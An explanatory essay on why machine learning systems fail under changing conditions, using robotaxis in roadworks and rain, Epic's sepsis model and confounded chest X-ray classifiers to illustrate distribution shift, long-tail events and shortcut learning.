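# Why machine learning fails in changing real-world conditions: self-driving cars in rain, floods and roadworks

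## What does it mean for a machine learning system to be brittle?

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, passed 500,000 driverless rides a week in the spring of 2026, according to Alphabet's chief executive (Pichai, 2026, *Q1 2026 earnings call*). In November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways because they had repeatedly driven into active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

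A machine learning system is brittle if its performance drops sharply after a change in conditions that a competent person would handle. For example, a self-driving system can drive millions of ordinary miles well and still fail to recognize that an unfamiliar arrangement of cones and trucks means a lane is closed, which a human driver would usually work out. Engineers build these systems by fitting software to data instead of writing out its rules, and much of the brittleness comes from how the systems are trained and tested.

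### Training, testing and the same-distribution assumption

The standard method is supervised learning. Engineers collect examples, each of them a pair: an input x and the correct response y. For a pedestrian detector, x is a camera image and y is the set of boxes that human labellers drew around the people in it. For a model that chooses where to drive, x can be a recording of the scene and y the path that the driver took. The model itself is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers. A loss function ℓ scores each answer, with zero for a correct one and higher values for worse ones, and training changes the numbers little by little to bring down the average loss over all n examples:

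(1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + ℓ(f(x₂), y₂) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

A large enough model could reach a low average loss by memorising its examples, so engineers hold some examples back as a test set, train on the rest, and measure the loss on the test set. If the test examples and all future cases are drawn independently from the same distribution, the test average is a trustworthy estimate of the average loss in use, even if nobody understands how the model reaches its answers. For example, with 10,000 independent test cases that the model gets either right or wrong, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality puts the measured error rate within about 1.4 percentage points of the true one, with at least 95% probability.

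The guarantee no longer holds once future cases come from a different distribution. Suppose a model errs on 0.5% of scenes with a dry road and on every scene with a flooded one, and 10 of the 10,000 test scenes show a flood. Its test error is only 0.6%. In a week of storms, when 30% of scenes show floodwater, the same model errs about 30% of the time. Without the ten flooded test scenes, two models that differ only in whether they stop at floodwater would get the same score. Collecting another million dry scenes would make the error estimate for dry roads more precise but provide no information about flooded ones.

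The training distribution is the mix of situations the training data came from, including how often each occurs. Any difference between this mix and the situations met in use is a distribution shift. A shift does not always cause failure. Waymo had opened in six new cities by April 2026, according to Pichai, even though streets in a new city differ from the old ones in many ways. But engineers cannot tell from a test score on the old distribution which changes the model will tolerate.

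### What counts as brittleness

A machine learning system is brittle to the extent that its error rate rises when conditions change. Every trained model makes mistakes, and most of them are ordinary error. A detector that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 may be unacceptably bad, but it isn't brittle if it performs as well on the road as it did in testing. A cluster of failures tied to one condition is much better evidence of brittleness than a single crash, which seldom establishes it. The California DMV's case against Waymo involves such a cluster. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the agency, the November incidents followed similar ones in May and came after corrective actions.

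Brittleness differs from a hardware fault, in which a part no longer does what its maker specified, as when a camera fails or a cable works loose. A brittle system can fail even when every part is in working order. A wet lens is a borderline case because the camera works but its images are unlike those in the training data. Here, brittleness includes such cases because people drive behind wet windscreens all the time.

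Vulnerability to deliberate attack is also separate from brittleness. An attacker searches for an input that will make a model fail, for instance by putting stickers on a stop sign until the software misreads it. The same underlying weakness may cause both kinds of failure, but rain and roadworks aren't chosen to produce the worst case. A system could therefore be easy to fool on purpose and still work well in bad weather.

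Because the definition uses a competent person as its standard, it doesn't require a system to do the impossible. If fog is so thick that a careful driver would pull over, a car that pulls over isn't being brittle. The standard is still imprecise, because nobody has specified how large a "large" loss must be, and people also drive into floodwater, including some who are otherwise competent drivers.

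### The parts of a self-driving car

Self-driving cars usually combine several kinds of sensor with different strengths. Waymo uses cameras to read signs and the colours of traffic lights, as described in its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Lidar measures distance and three-dimensional shape by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Radar does the same with radio waves, tracks speed, and works through heavy rain, fog or dust that would block a camera's view. Microphones pick up sirens. As announced, Waymo's sixth-generation system had 13 cameras, 4 lidars and 6 radars, with overlapping fields of view to help in bad conditions (Waymo, 2024). Cleaning systems clear raindrops, grime and ice from the cameras, and Waymo relies on lidar and radar where a camera's view is still limited (Waymo, 2026).

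Software then does three jobs. Perception turns the raw signals into a description of the scene, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead on the right, moving at walking pace. Prediction estimates where each road user will go over the next few seconds. Planning picks a path for the car, and a controller converts the path into steering, braking and acceleration. In the classical modular design, each job has one or more programs of its own. Waymo's early cars had one model to detect pedestrians, another to track cars and another to detect when a light had turned green.

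Engineers can test such modules one at a time, which makes faults easier to find. Their weakness is that information can be lost between them. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* explains that in early systems a programmer decided what to record about each object. For a vehicle, this might be its type, its speed and whether a turn signal was on. The planner received nothing else, so if no one had included a field for standing water, it could not take account of the water, even if the cameras had recorded it clearly.

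Many driverless cars also carry a detailed stored map of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals. Waymo describes its map as a "prior", an expectation that the sensor data then confirm or correct, and says it helps in poor visibility. The map also frees computing power for new features of the road, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. Waymo updates its maps continuously, but a map still shows the road as it was. During roadworks and floods, the map no longer matches the road, and the software has to give the sensors more weight than the map.

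The last part is remote assistance, in which human staff at a distance advise a driverless car when it asks for help. Waymo (2024) compared it to phoning a friend and stressed that the car's own software stays in control. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 agents were on duty at any one time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) used state data to count 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter of 2026, about 4 for every 100 rides, or roughly one every 200 miles.

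Sources disagree about whether these remote workers are in effect drivers. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the company told Congress they never steer. The company said the closest they come, prompting a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, had not happened outside training. The safety specialist Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, calls them remote drivers "in a very real sense", though not full teleoperators. After questioning seven companies, Senator Markey's office (2026) described the job as giving approvals or clarifications, and an approval can determine whether a car goes forward. For brittleness, it matters more that the car has to request this help. If the software has classified a closed lane as open with high confidence, it may not send a request.

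### Modular and end-to-end designs

An end-to-end model replaces the chain of programs with one trained model that turns sensor data into a driving path or controls. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developers of such systems, and Tesla's uses only cameras. Tesla earlier preferred explicit modules because they were easier to debug. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company gave them up after finding that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI). Wayve in effect claims that a single network is less brittle, arguing that it adapts more easily to new cities and driving conditions.

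Waymo publicly rejects the pure form of this design. Its vice president of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety bar at the scale at which it operates. It has not gone back to hand-written modules, though. The system that the company presents in Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) has three large learned components:

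- A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and quickly produces a list of objects, along with embeddings, which are strings of numbers whose meaning the model works out in training.
- A vision-language model, built with Google's Gemini, handles scenes that call for general knowledge. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear, where the sensible move is to take another route.
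- A world decoder takes the output of both, predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths for the car.

A separate validation layer then checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.

Waymo differs less from Tesla and Wayve than the companies' marketing suggests. Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo has pointed out that "end-to-end" strictly describes a way of training, in which the error signal from the final driving decision runs back through the whole network and adjusts every part. Waymo trains its three components this way. Wayve's own diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI suspects that both camps overstate their differences. They do differ in whether the system produces intermediate results that engineers, or another program, can check. Waymo's encoder outputs a list of objects, so a tester can check whether the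 pedestrian is on it. If a model outputs only steering, the tester can see that the car turned but has to guess why.

Both designs depend on the same-distribution assumption. Hand-written modules fail on whatever their programmers left out, and Waymo gives "brittle human priors" as a reason for moving away from them. A learned model depends on what its data contained. Waymo's argument for a middle course is plausible, since a checker with fixed limits does not degrade when the scenery changes. But the company offers no figures for the comparison and, as Axios notes, has a head start to protect. Its own cars also drove into closed roadworks despite having lidar, maps and a validation layer.

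### Who is responsible, and where the car may drive

How much harm a brittle model can do depends on whether a human is watching the road. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed while a human watches the road and remains responsible. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the system in its customers' cars, is level 2, so it is driver assistance despite its name. Level 3 lets the human look away but requires them to take over on request. At level 4, the car needs no human driver within set conditions, and level 5 would remove those conditions. Waymo's robotaxis are level 4. They use an automated driving system (ADS), meaning hardware and software that drive without a human watching the road. Tesla is also moving into robotaxis. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving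 on freeways*, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety defects in the US, opened an investigation into Tesla's Cybercab one day after its launch in Austin.

Whether a human supervises the car affects the evidence as well as the liability. If a supervising driver brakes for traffic cones when the model fails to, no crash is recorded. The crash record then reflects the driver and the software together, so supervised miles are weak evidence of how the same software would perform alone. Waymo similarly says that driving without a human exposes situations that people "might unconsciously smooth over". The company has an interest in saying so, because its rivals plan to turn driver assistance into driverless cars, but the reasoning is sound.

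The "set conditions" of an automated driving system (ADS) are called its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and times in which it is approved to drive. The California order removed freeways from Waymo's ODD in that state but kept surface streets. Waymo itself then suspended freeway rides in its other markets.

An operational design domain (ODD) is partly an attempt to make the same-distribution assumption hold by restricting the conditions in which a car drives. If the system has proved itself only on city streets in fair weather, the operator keeps it there. But an ODD is a short verbal description that doesn't specify every situation the car may meet or how often each occurs. "Freeways in Phoenix, day and night" covers an empty road at noon and also a night when a crew has closed two lanes. A car can therefore stay within its ODD and still meet situations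 far outside anything in its training data.

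## What changes between the training data and the road?

The mix of situations on the road can differ from the mix in the training data in several ways. Engineers can correct for some differences with data they already have, but others require new data. For some, no amount of data will help until the model receives different inputs.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write p(x, y) for the probability that an input x and a correct response y occur together. It can be split into factors in two ways:

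p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x) = p(y) × p(x | y)

Here p(x) is how often the input x occurs, and p(y | x), the probability of y given x, is how often y is the correct response to it. The other split uses p(y), how often y is the correct response, and p(x | y), how often x occurs when y is correct. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) defines three types of distribution shift, in each of which one factor changes while the other factor in the same split stays fixed.

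In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes while the distribution of outputs for a given input, p(y | x), stays the same. Suppose a fleet trained mostly in a desert city moves to one where it rains often. More of its camera images show wet streets, but the right response to each one is the same as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) credits the statistician Shimodaira with introducing the idea in 2000.

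In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x | y) does not. For example, there are far more pedestrians than usual outside a stadium after a match, but each of them looks like any other pedestrian. Suppose an indistinct shape is 50 times as likely to appear when a pedestrian is present as when none is. If 1% of scenes contain a pedestrian, the shape is a person about 34% of the time. If 20% do, as outside the stadium, it is a person about 93% of the time. A detector that still assumes the 1% rate will greatly underestimate the probability that the shape is a person.

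In concept shift, p(y | x) changes. Most American cities let drivers turn right at a red light after stopping, but New York City forbids it unless a sign permits it, so the same picture of a red light and an empty crossing has a different correct response in each place. For a model moved to New York, more training examples from a city that allows the turn would only increase its confidence in the wrong answer. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) describes concept shift as the hardest type to handle, because no learning system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and answers.

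Real changes usually mix several kinds of shift, which can be hard to tell apart. If a detector starts giving middling scores more often, there may be more pedestrians about, or more posters and shop dummies that resemble them. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* considers the case in which the new data have no labels. Under its assumptions, those data alone are not enough to distinguish label shift from covariate shift, so somebody has to label a sample of the new scenes.

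### A lane line beside cones

A driver should normally follow a painted lane line, but should leave it when the line runs straight ahead and a row of cones leads traffic off to the left.

Whether roadworks are a concept shift or a covariate shift depends on what the model receives as input. Suppose an earlier module passes the planner only the position of the line. The planner's input is then the same with and without cones, but the correct response differs. No function of the line's position can be right in both cases, so the roadworks are a concept shift for this planner. If the model instead receives the whole image, a line with cones is a different input from a bare line, and the correct response to each has not changed. Cones have only become more common, so the same roadworks are a covariate shift.

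The type of shift therefore depends on both what happened in the street and what the model receives as input. A million extra construction scenes would not help the planner that receives only the line, because it needs another input. They could help a model whose images include the cones, but that model might still steer by the line if the line was a reliable guide almost everywhere in training. Similarly, a model can learn both rules for red lights if its input also identifies the city.

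If the training distribution contains no scenes with cones, p(y | x) is undefined for those scenes, so under these definitions it makes no sense to ask whether it has changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) proposes a definition meant to avoid this problem. It uses optimal transport, a method for mapping one distribution onto another with the least total movement, to pair situations in training with situations in use, and then compares the correct responses within each pair. For instance, a coned-off lane might be paired with a lane blocked by a parked lorry. The result depends on how the analyst measures the distance between two scenes, and it is far from obvious how to do that for driving.

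### The same model with a different mix

Covariate shift alone can raise a model's average error, as in the earlier example of a week of storms. Take a milder case, in which a model errs on 0.1% of scenes in dry weather and 2% in rain, and 5% of the training and test scenes are rainy. The average error is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 2% = 0.195%

In a city where 40% of scenes are rainy, it becomes

0.60 × 0.1% + 0.40 × 2% = 0.86%

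That is more than four times as high. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists this pattern separately as sub-population shift, in which the groups stay the same and only their shares change. It is the easiest kind to manage, because engineers who know the error in each group can predict the new average error with simple arithmetic.

Developers often miss changes between the training data and the road, partly because of how they test. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, took about 45,000 scenarios from Waymo's public motion data and trained models to predict where road users would go next. When they split the scenarios at random, average test errors stayed within about 1% of the errors on the validation data. They then held back for testing the 15% of scenarios with the most background road users, those that human annotators had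 not marked as affecting the car's behaviour, and deleted these road users from the test scenes. The predictions should not have depended on them, but distance errors rose by 20% to 24%, and the share of predictions that missed altogether rose by 26%. Some of the increase may come from the held-back scenes being harder anyway. The predicted collision rate fell by 22%, possibly because the deletions left fewer road users to hit. Even so, testing on a random split did not reveal the larger errors.

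Conditions also change together. In *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, Mallak and Maalouf (2026) varied five factors in a driving simulator: rural or urban scene, season, weather, day or night, and whether the other road users were cars or animals. These options give 96 combinations. Moving from rural to urban roads, or from day to night, cut performance by about 31%, several times the effect of moderate rain. The losses did not simply add up. Some pairs of changes partly cancelled out, while changing season and time of day together was particularly damaging. With three changes at once, every model without pretrained image features succeeded less than half the time. These were small research models, trained on 14 recorded drives in the main comparison, so the percentages do not carry over to a commercial robotaxi. The more general lesson is that changes interact, so an engineer who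 has measured the error at night and the error in snow still has to measure it on a snowy night.

### Importance weighting

If engineers know how the mix will change, they can correct for it before the car arrives. Importance weighting gives each example a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in training:

w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x)

When the loss is multiplied by this weight, p_train cancels and p_use takes its place. Summed over all inputs, with ℓ(x) for the average loss on x:

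Σ p_train(x) × w(x) × ℓ(x) = Σ p_use(x) × ℓ(x)

In the example above, rain gets a weight of 0.40 / 0.05 = 8 and dry weather gets 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63. Applying these weights to the old test results gives an error of 0.86%, which is correct for the rainy city even though the data came from somewhere else. Engineers can also put the weights into the training loss, so that an error in rain counts about 13 times as much as an error in dry weather.

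The weight depends on the input x alone only when the change is a covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) covers a more general case, in which the weight is the product of one factor for the input and one for the response. Under covariate shift only the input factor remains, and under label shift only the response factor remains. Input weights cannot correct for concept shift, because the old labels are wrong in the new conditions however they are weighted.

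Weighting also makes the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, (Σw)² / Σw², 10,000 test scenes with these weights are about as informative as 2,800 unweighted ones, because the 500 rainy scenes carry 40% of the total weight. Rarer conditions make the estimate much less precise. Suppose 2 of the 10,000 scenes show floodwater, but 1% of scenes in use will. Each flooded scene then has a weight of 50, and a mistake on one of them changes the estimated error rate by half a percentage point.

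The method fails if the data contain no flooded scenes. The ratio's denominator is zero and there is no example to weight, so the weighted average leaves floods out and looks as reassuring as before. Engineers also need to know p_use. Weather records provide it for rain, but hardly any comparable records exist for misplaced cones.

### A bound on the error in new conditions

Learning theory offers a limit on how bad the error can get, even when nobody can compute the weights. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, asked when a classifier trained on one distribution, the source S, will do well on another, the target T. Their result covers yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a lane is open. For every model h in the class H of models under consideration,

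ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

The terms ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the model's error rates on the source and the target. The distance d depends on how often two models in H disagree on source inputs and how often they disagree on target inputs. Half of d is the largest gap between these two rates for any pair of models in H. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves. In words, the error in use is at most the error in the old conditions, plus a measure of how different the new inputs are for models of this kind, plus a measure of how poorly even the best single model would handle both sets of conditions.

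The rain example shows how loose the bound can be. A flexible class of models contains two that agree on every dry scene and disagree on every rainy one. They disagree on 5% of scenes in training and 40% in use, so half of d is at least 35 percentage points. The bound therefore allows an error rate above 35%, when the actual rate is 0.86%, which makes it too loose for a regulator to use in deciding whether to approve a car.

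The bound is more useful for showing what engineers would have to know. They can estimate d from unlabelled recordings of the new conditions, but not λ, which depends on the correct responses in those conditions. For the planner that receives only the lane line, λ is large because the correct response is to leave the line in the roadworks and follow it everywhere else, and no model can tell from the line alone which applies. The distance d could still be zero, since the lines look the same in both places, and an engineer who measured only the inputs would conclude that nothing had changed. An error rate also doesn't distinguish serious errors from minor ones, so a needless stop counts the same as a drive into deep water.

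### The long tail

Rain is common enough for engineers to measure, but most odd events on the road are too rare. The long tail consists of the many kinds of event that are each rare but together common. Suppose a system mishandles 1,000 kinds of event, and a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles. Together they occur once in 100,000 miles. If engineers make the system handle one kind correctly every time, the average distance between mishandled events grows from 100,000 miles to about 100,100.

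A model can lack relevant training examples even without a distribution shift. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman separates two situations in which examples are missing. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is unlike those in the training data, as a road that is frozen, flooded or still damp after rain would be for a car trained only on dry and wet ones. Other events belong to the distribution that the engineers sampled but are too rare to have turned up, such as a dry road made slippery by spilled oil. Koopman compares them to a lottery's grand prize, which is part of the game but would probably not appear in a record of a million tickets. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) point out in *Blind-Spot Mass* that in such cases a test can correctly find no distribution shift while the system remains unreliable.

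Many rare events are combinations of ordinary things. Koopman's example is a person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign. If the pole is fixed in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, and the car should stop, let them cross and then go. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign round. Any reasonable training set includes pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but there are many more ways to combine such objects than there are objects.

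Nobody can list the missing kinds, but there is a way to estimate how often they will occur. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised it during their wartime work on German ciphers, and Good published it in 1953. Take N recorded events, sort them into kinds, and count the kinds that occur exactly once, f₁. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event will be of a kind not yet seen is

f₁ / N

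We can pick one recorded event at random and treat it as if it had not happened yet. It would be new to the rest of the record exactly when it is the only one of its kind, and the chance of picking such an event is f₁ / N.

With the 1,000 kinds of event above, a fleet would have met about 2,000 events after 200 million miles, an average of two of each kind. Because events occur at random, about 135 kinds would not have occurred at all and about 271 would have occurred once. The estimated chance that the next event is of an unseen kind is 271 / 2,000, or 13.5%, which matches the 135 unseen kinds out of 1,000. The fleet should meet a new kind about every 740,000 miles. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives the worst-case squared error of the estimate as about 0.6/N for N events, so the typical error with 2,000 events is less than two percentage points.

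The Good–Turing formula has two weaknesses for driving. *NOVA* (2026) states the theorem for independent draws from one fixed distribution, so an estimate for Phoenix doesn't apply to Boston in winter. The estimate also depends on how finely events are divided into kinds. Pal and colleagues show this with data from motion sensors worn on the body. The recordings fell into 14 states when sorted by activity alone, and 78 when the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement were included. With a still finer division, about 95% of the data fell into states with fewer than five examples, and hospital records gave a similar figure. Almost any dataset will look sparse if it is divided finely enough, which makes the 95% less alarming. The hospital set also had only 275 admissions, and the published figures use simple sample shares instead of the Good–Turing formula. For a car, "roadworks" may count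 as one kind of event or ten thousand, and the right number depends on which differences call for different driving.

Koopman (2018) used similar arithmetic in *Software Risk and Autonomy* to ask what a billion miles of testing would achieve. In both of his examples, the untested car encounters a dangerous surprise once every million miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
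| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Kinds seen in 1 billion test miles | All, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing every kind seen | No surprises left, with luck | 1.01 million |

The two cars have the same safety record on the day testing begins, so their makers cannot tell from the record which situation they are in. They could tell from the Good–Turing estimate, f₁ / N. After a billion miles, it would be close to zero for the car that faces few kinds of surprise, because nearly all of them would have repeated, and about 99% for the car that faces a heavy tail. An operator that published how many of its incidents were the first of their kind would therefore reveal more about its future safety than one that published only its incident rate.

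In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a summary from the same year, Koopman concludes that a cycle of driving, failing and fixing may never reach acceptable safety, and that cars also need a way to detect when they meet something unexpected. His arithmetic is sound, but only evidence from real roads can show whether they resemble the right-hand column, and he puts a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his own slide. The example also assumes that each fix cures only one kind of event. A model that learns to stop at one type of barrier may well stop at similar ones, which would make progress faster than the table suggests. Progress can also be slower, because, as Koopman now warns, retraining does not always cure even the failure it targets. He cites an attempt to teach Waymo's cars to stop for school buses.

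### The same problem in hospitals

These problems also affect machine learning outside cars. Epic Systems, a medical records software company, sells a model that scores hospital patients for their risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Treating sepsis early saves lives. Epic built the first version of the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to the trade publication Healthcare Innovation, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

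Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2021). Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, "substantially worse" than Epic had reported. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Later work found that the AUC varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range from 0.47 to 0.83 across outside validations of the model's first version.

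Different patients explained only part of the gap. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Whether a patient counted as septic, and from what hour, could therefore depend on the definition. In the terms used for driving, p(y | x) had changed, so at least some of the gap was concept shift. The first version of the tool also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe these once they suspect an infection, so the score may partly have reflected a diagnosis they had already made.

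Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can fine-tune on their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it through 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it first. It beat the old version at every site. It still performed quite differently from one site to the next:

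| Health system | Sepsis rate among patients analysed | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 38.9% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 44.2% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 71.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 60.3% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The researchers think the mix of cases explains much of the variation. Sepsis that patients already have when they arrive is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay, and the model did better at sites where more cases began in the emergency department. Complicated stays are the harder cases here, as wet roads were in the rain example. The explanation is plausible for these four sites, but the study did not score the model separately on the two groups of patients.

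Label shift also matters here. At Michigan, the model flagged 60% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without, and 13% of the flagged patients had sepsis. If those two rates held in a population where only 1.8% of patients had sepsis, as at MetroHealth, the share of flagged patients with sepsis would fall to about 6% with no change in the model. The actual share at MetroHealth was 20%, because the model was better there at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without.

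Emory needed a cut-off score of 37 to catch 60% of cases. Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with that cut-off, and the software would not have signalled a fault. Wong, Currey and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model on its own patients before relying on it. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic, and more than 100 healthcare organizations were still using the old one.

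## Why do models learn cues that later stop working?

The antibiotic prescriptions in Epic's first sepsis model are a spurious cue, meaning a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Models learn such cues because of how they are trained, and tests on held-out data often miss them.

### Why easy cues win

Training lowers the average loss over the recorded examples, and any feature that helps predict the responses in those examples will lower it, whatever the reason for the connection. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a model that has to tell cows from camels. If most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, the model can get nearly every answer right from the colour of the ground, but it then fails on a cow on a beach.

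When two features predict the answer equally well, the model tends to rely on the one that is easier to learn. Suppose a simple model predicts whether a lane is closed. In every training scene with a closed lane, there is both a large lit arrow board and a row of small cones. The board gives a signal of +3 if present and −3 if absent, and the cones give +1 or −1. The model multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results, and outputs "closed" if the total is positive.

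Both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its signal, so the two weights grow in the ratio 3 to 1. The board then contributes 3 × 3 = 9 to the total for every 1 × 1 = 1 from the cones. The training steps shrink as the model's errors do, so the cones' weight never catches up. If a crew later closes a lane with cones alone, the total is −9 + 1 = −8, compared with −10 for an ordinary open lane. The model therefore classifies the closed lane as open, almost as confidently as it does an open one, whereas a model that used only the cones would have classified it correctly.

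Deep neural networks are far more complicated but show a similar tendency. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on test data from the training distribution but fails on data from a different distribution. The rule a network learns depends on its architecture, its data, its loss function and the method that adjusts its weights. The usual loss function for classification encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor, and the usual methods for adjusting weights favour simple functions.

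Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new images with the same arrangement, but when the shapes appeared elsewhere, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned their positions. More images with the same arrangement would not have helped, because position would still have predicted the shape. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, would have avoided this shortcut, but engineers can design a network to avoid a shortcut only if they have thought of it.

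### Colored MNIST

In the stars and moons example, the shortcut and the intended rule score equally well in training, but a shortcut can also score better. Arjovsky and colleagues built an example of this from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They labeled digits 0 to 4 as 0 and digits 5 to 9 as 1, then flipped a random 25% of the labels. A model that reads every digit perfectly can therefore match only 75% of the labels.

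They then coloured each image red or green. The colour matched the label (red for 1, green for 0) in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in another and only 10% in the test set. The table compares two simple rules with two trained networks.

| | Accuracy in training | Accuracy in the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that uses only colour | 85% | 10% |
| Rule that uses only shape | 75% | 75% |
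| Network trained on coloured images | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |

The network given colour images relied mainly on colour. No rule based on colour and shape can correctly classify more than 85% of new images from the training distribution, so the network probably reached 87.4% on its training images by memorising some of them. It classified 17.1% of the test images correctly, whereas colour alone would have given 10%, which suggests that it also used shape to some extent.

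An engineer who held back a random part of the training data and chose the model that scored higher on it would have chosen the one that relied on colour. But the training data contained evidence against colour, which matched the label 80% of the time in one training set and 90% in the other, while shape matched it 75% of the time in both. Pooling and shuffling the two sets, which is common practice, hides this difference. Invariant risk minimization, the training method that Arjovsky and colleagues propose, is designed to use it.

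Colored MNIST is harsher than most changes on the road because the cue reverses instead of becoming less reliable. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a red 7 has the label 1 is about 94% in the pooled training data and 25% in the test set. This is a concept shift, and no model could have done well on both sets by using colour and shape in the same way. Without the label noise, shape would have been right every time and colour would have offered no advantage.

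### X-rays that revealed the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found the same problem in real medical data in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*. They trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays, using 158,323 images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana.

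A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays from the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from both sources combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Its AUC was also lower on each training source separately, at 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for the NIH. Combining the two made the task easier because 91% of the images with pneumonia came from Mount Sinai and 80% of those without it came from the NIH. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

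A separate network correctly identified which hospital more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays came from. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark left and right. Most other regions of an NIH image were also enough to identify its source, so covering the token would not have solved the problem.

Zech and colleagues then tested whether the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible. They assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In each group, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the division of those cases between the hospitals varied.

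| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The better a patient's hospital predicted the diagnosis, the better the network did on X-rays from familiar hospitals and the worse it did on those from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original comparison, in which the hospitals also differed in their patients and in how they labelled images. At Mount Sinai, for example, an X-ray counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Also, networks trained at just one of the other hospitals did not do significantly worse in Indiana than at that hospital.

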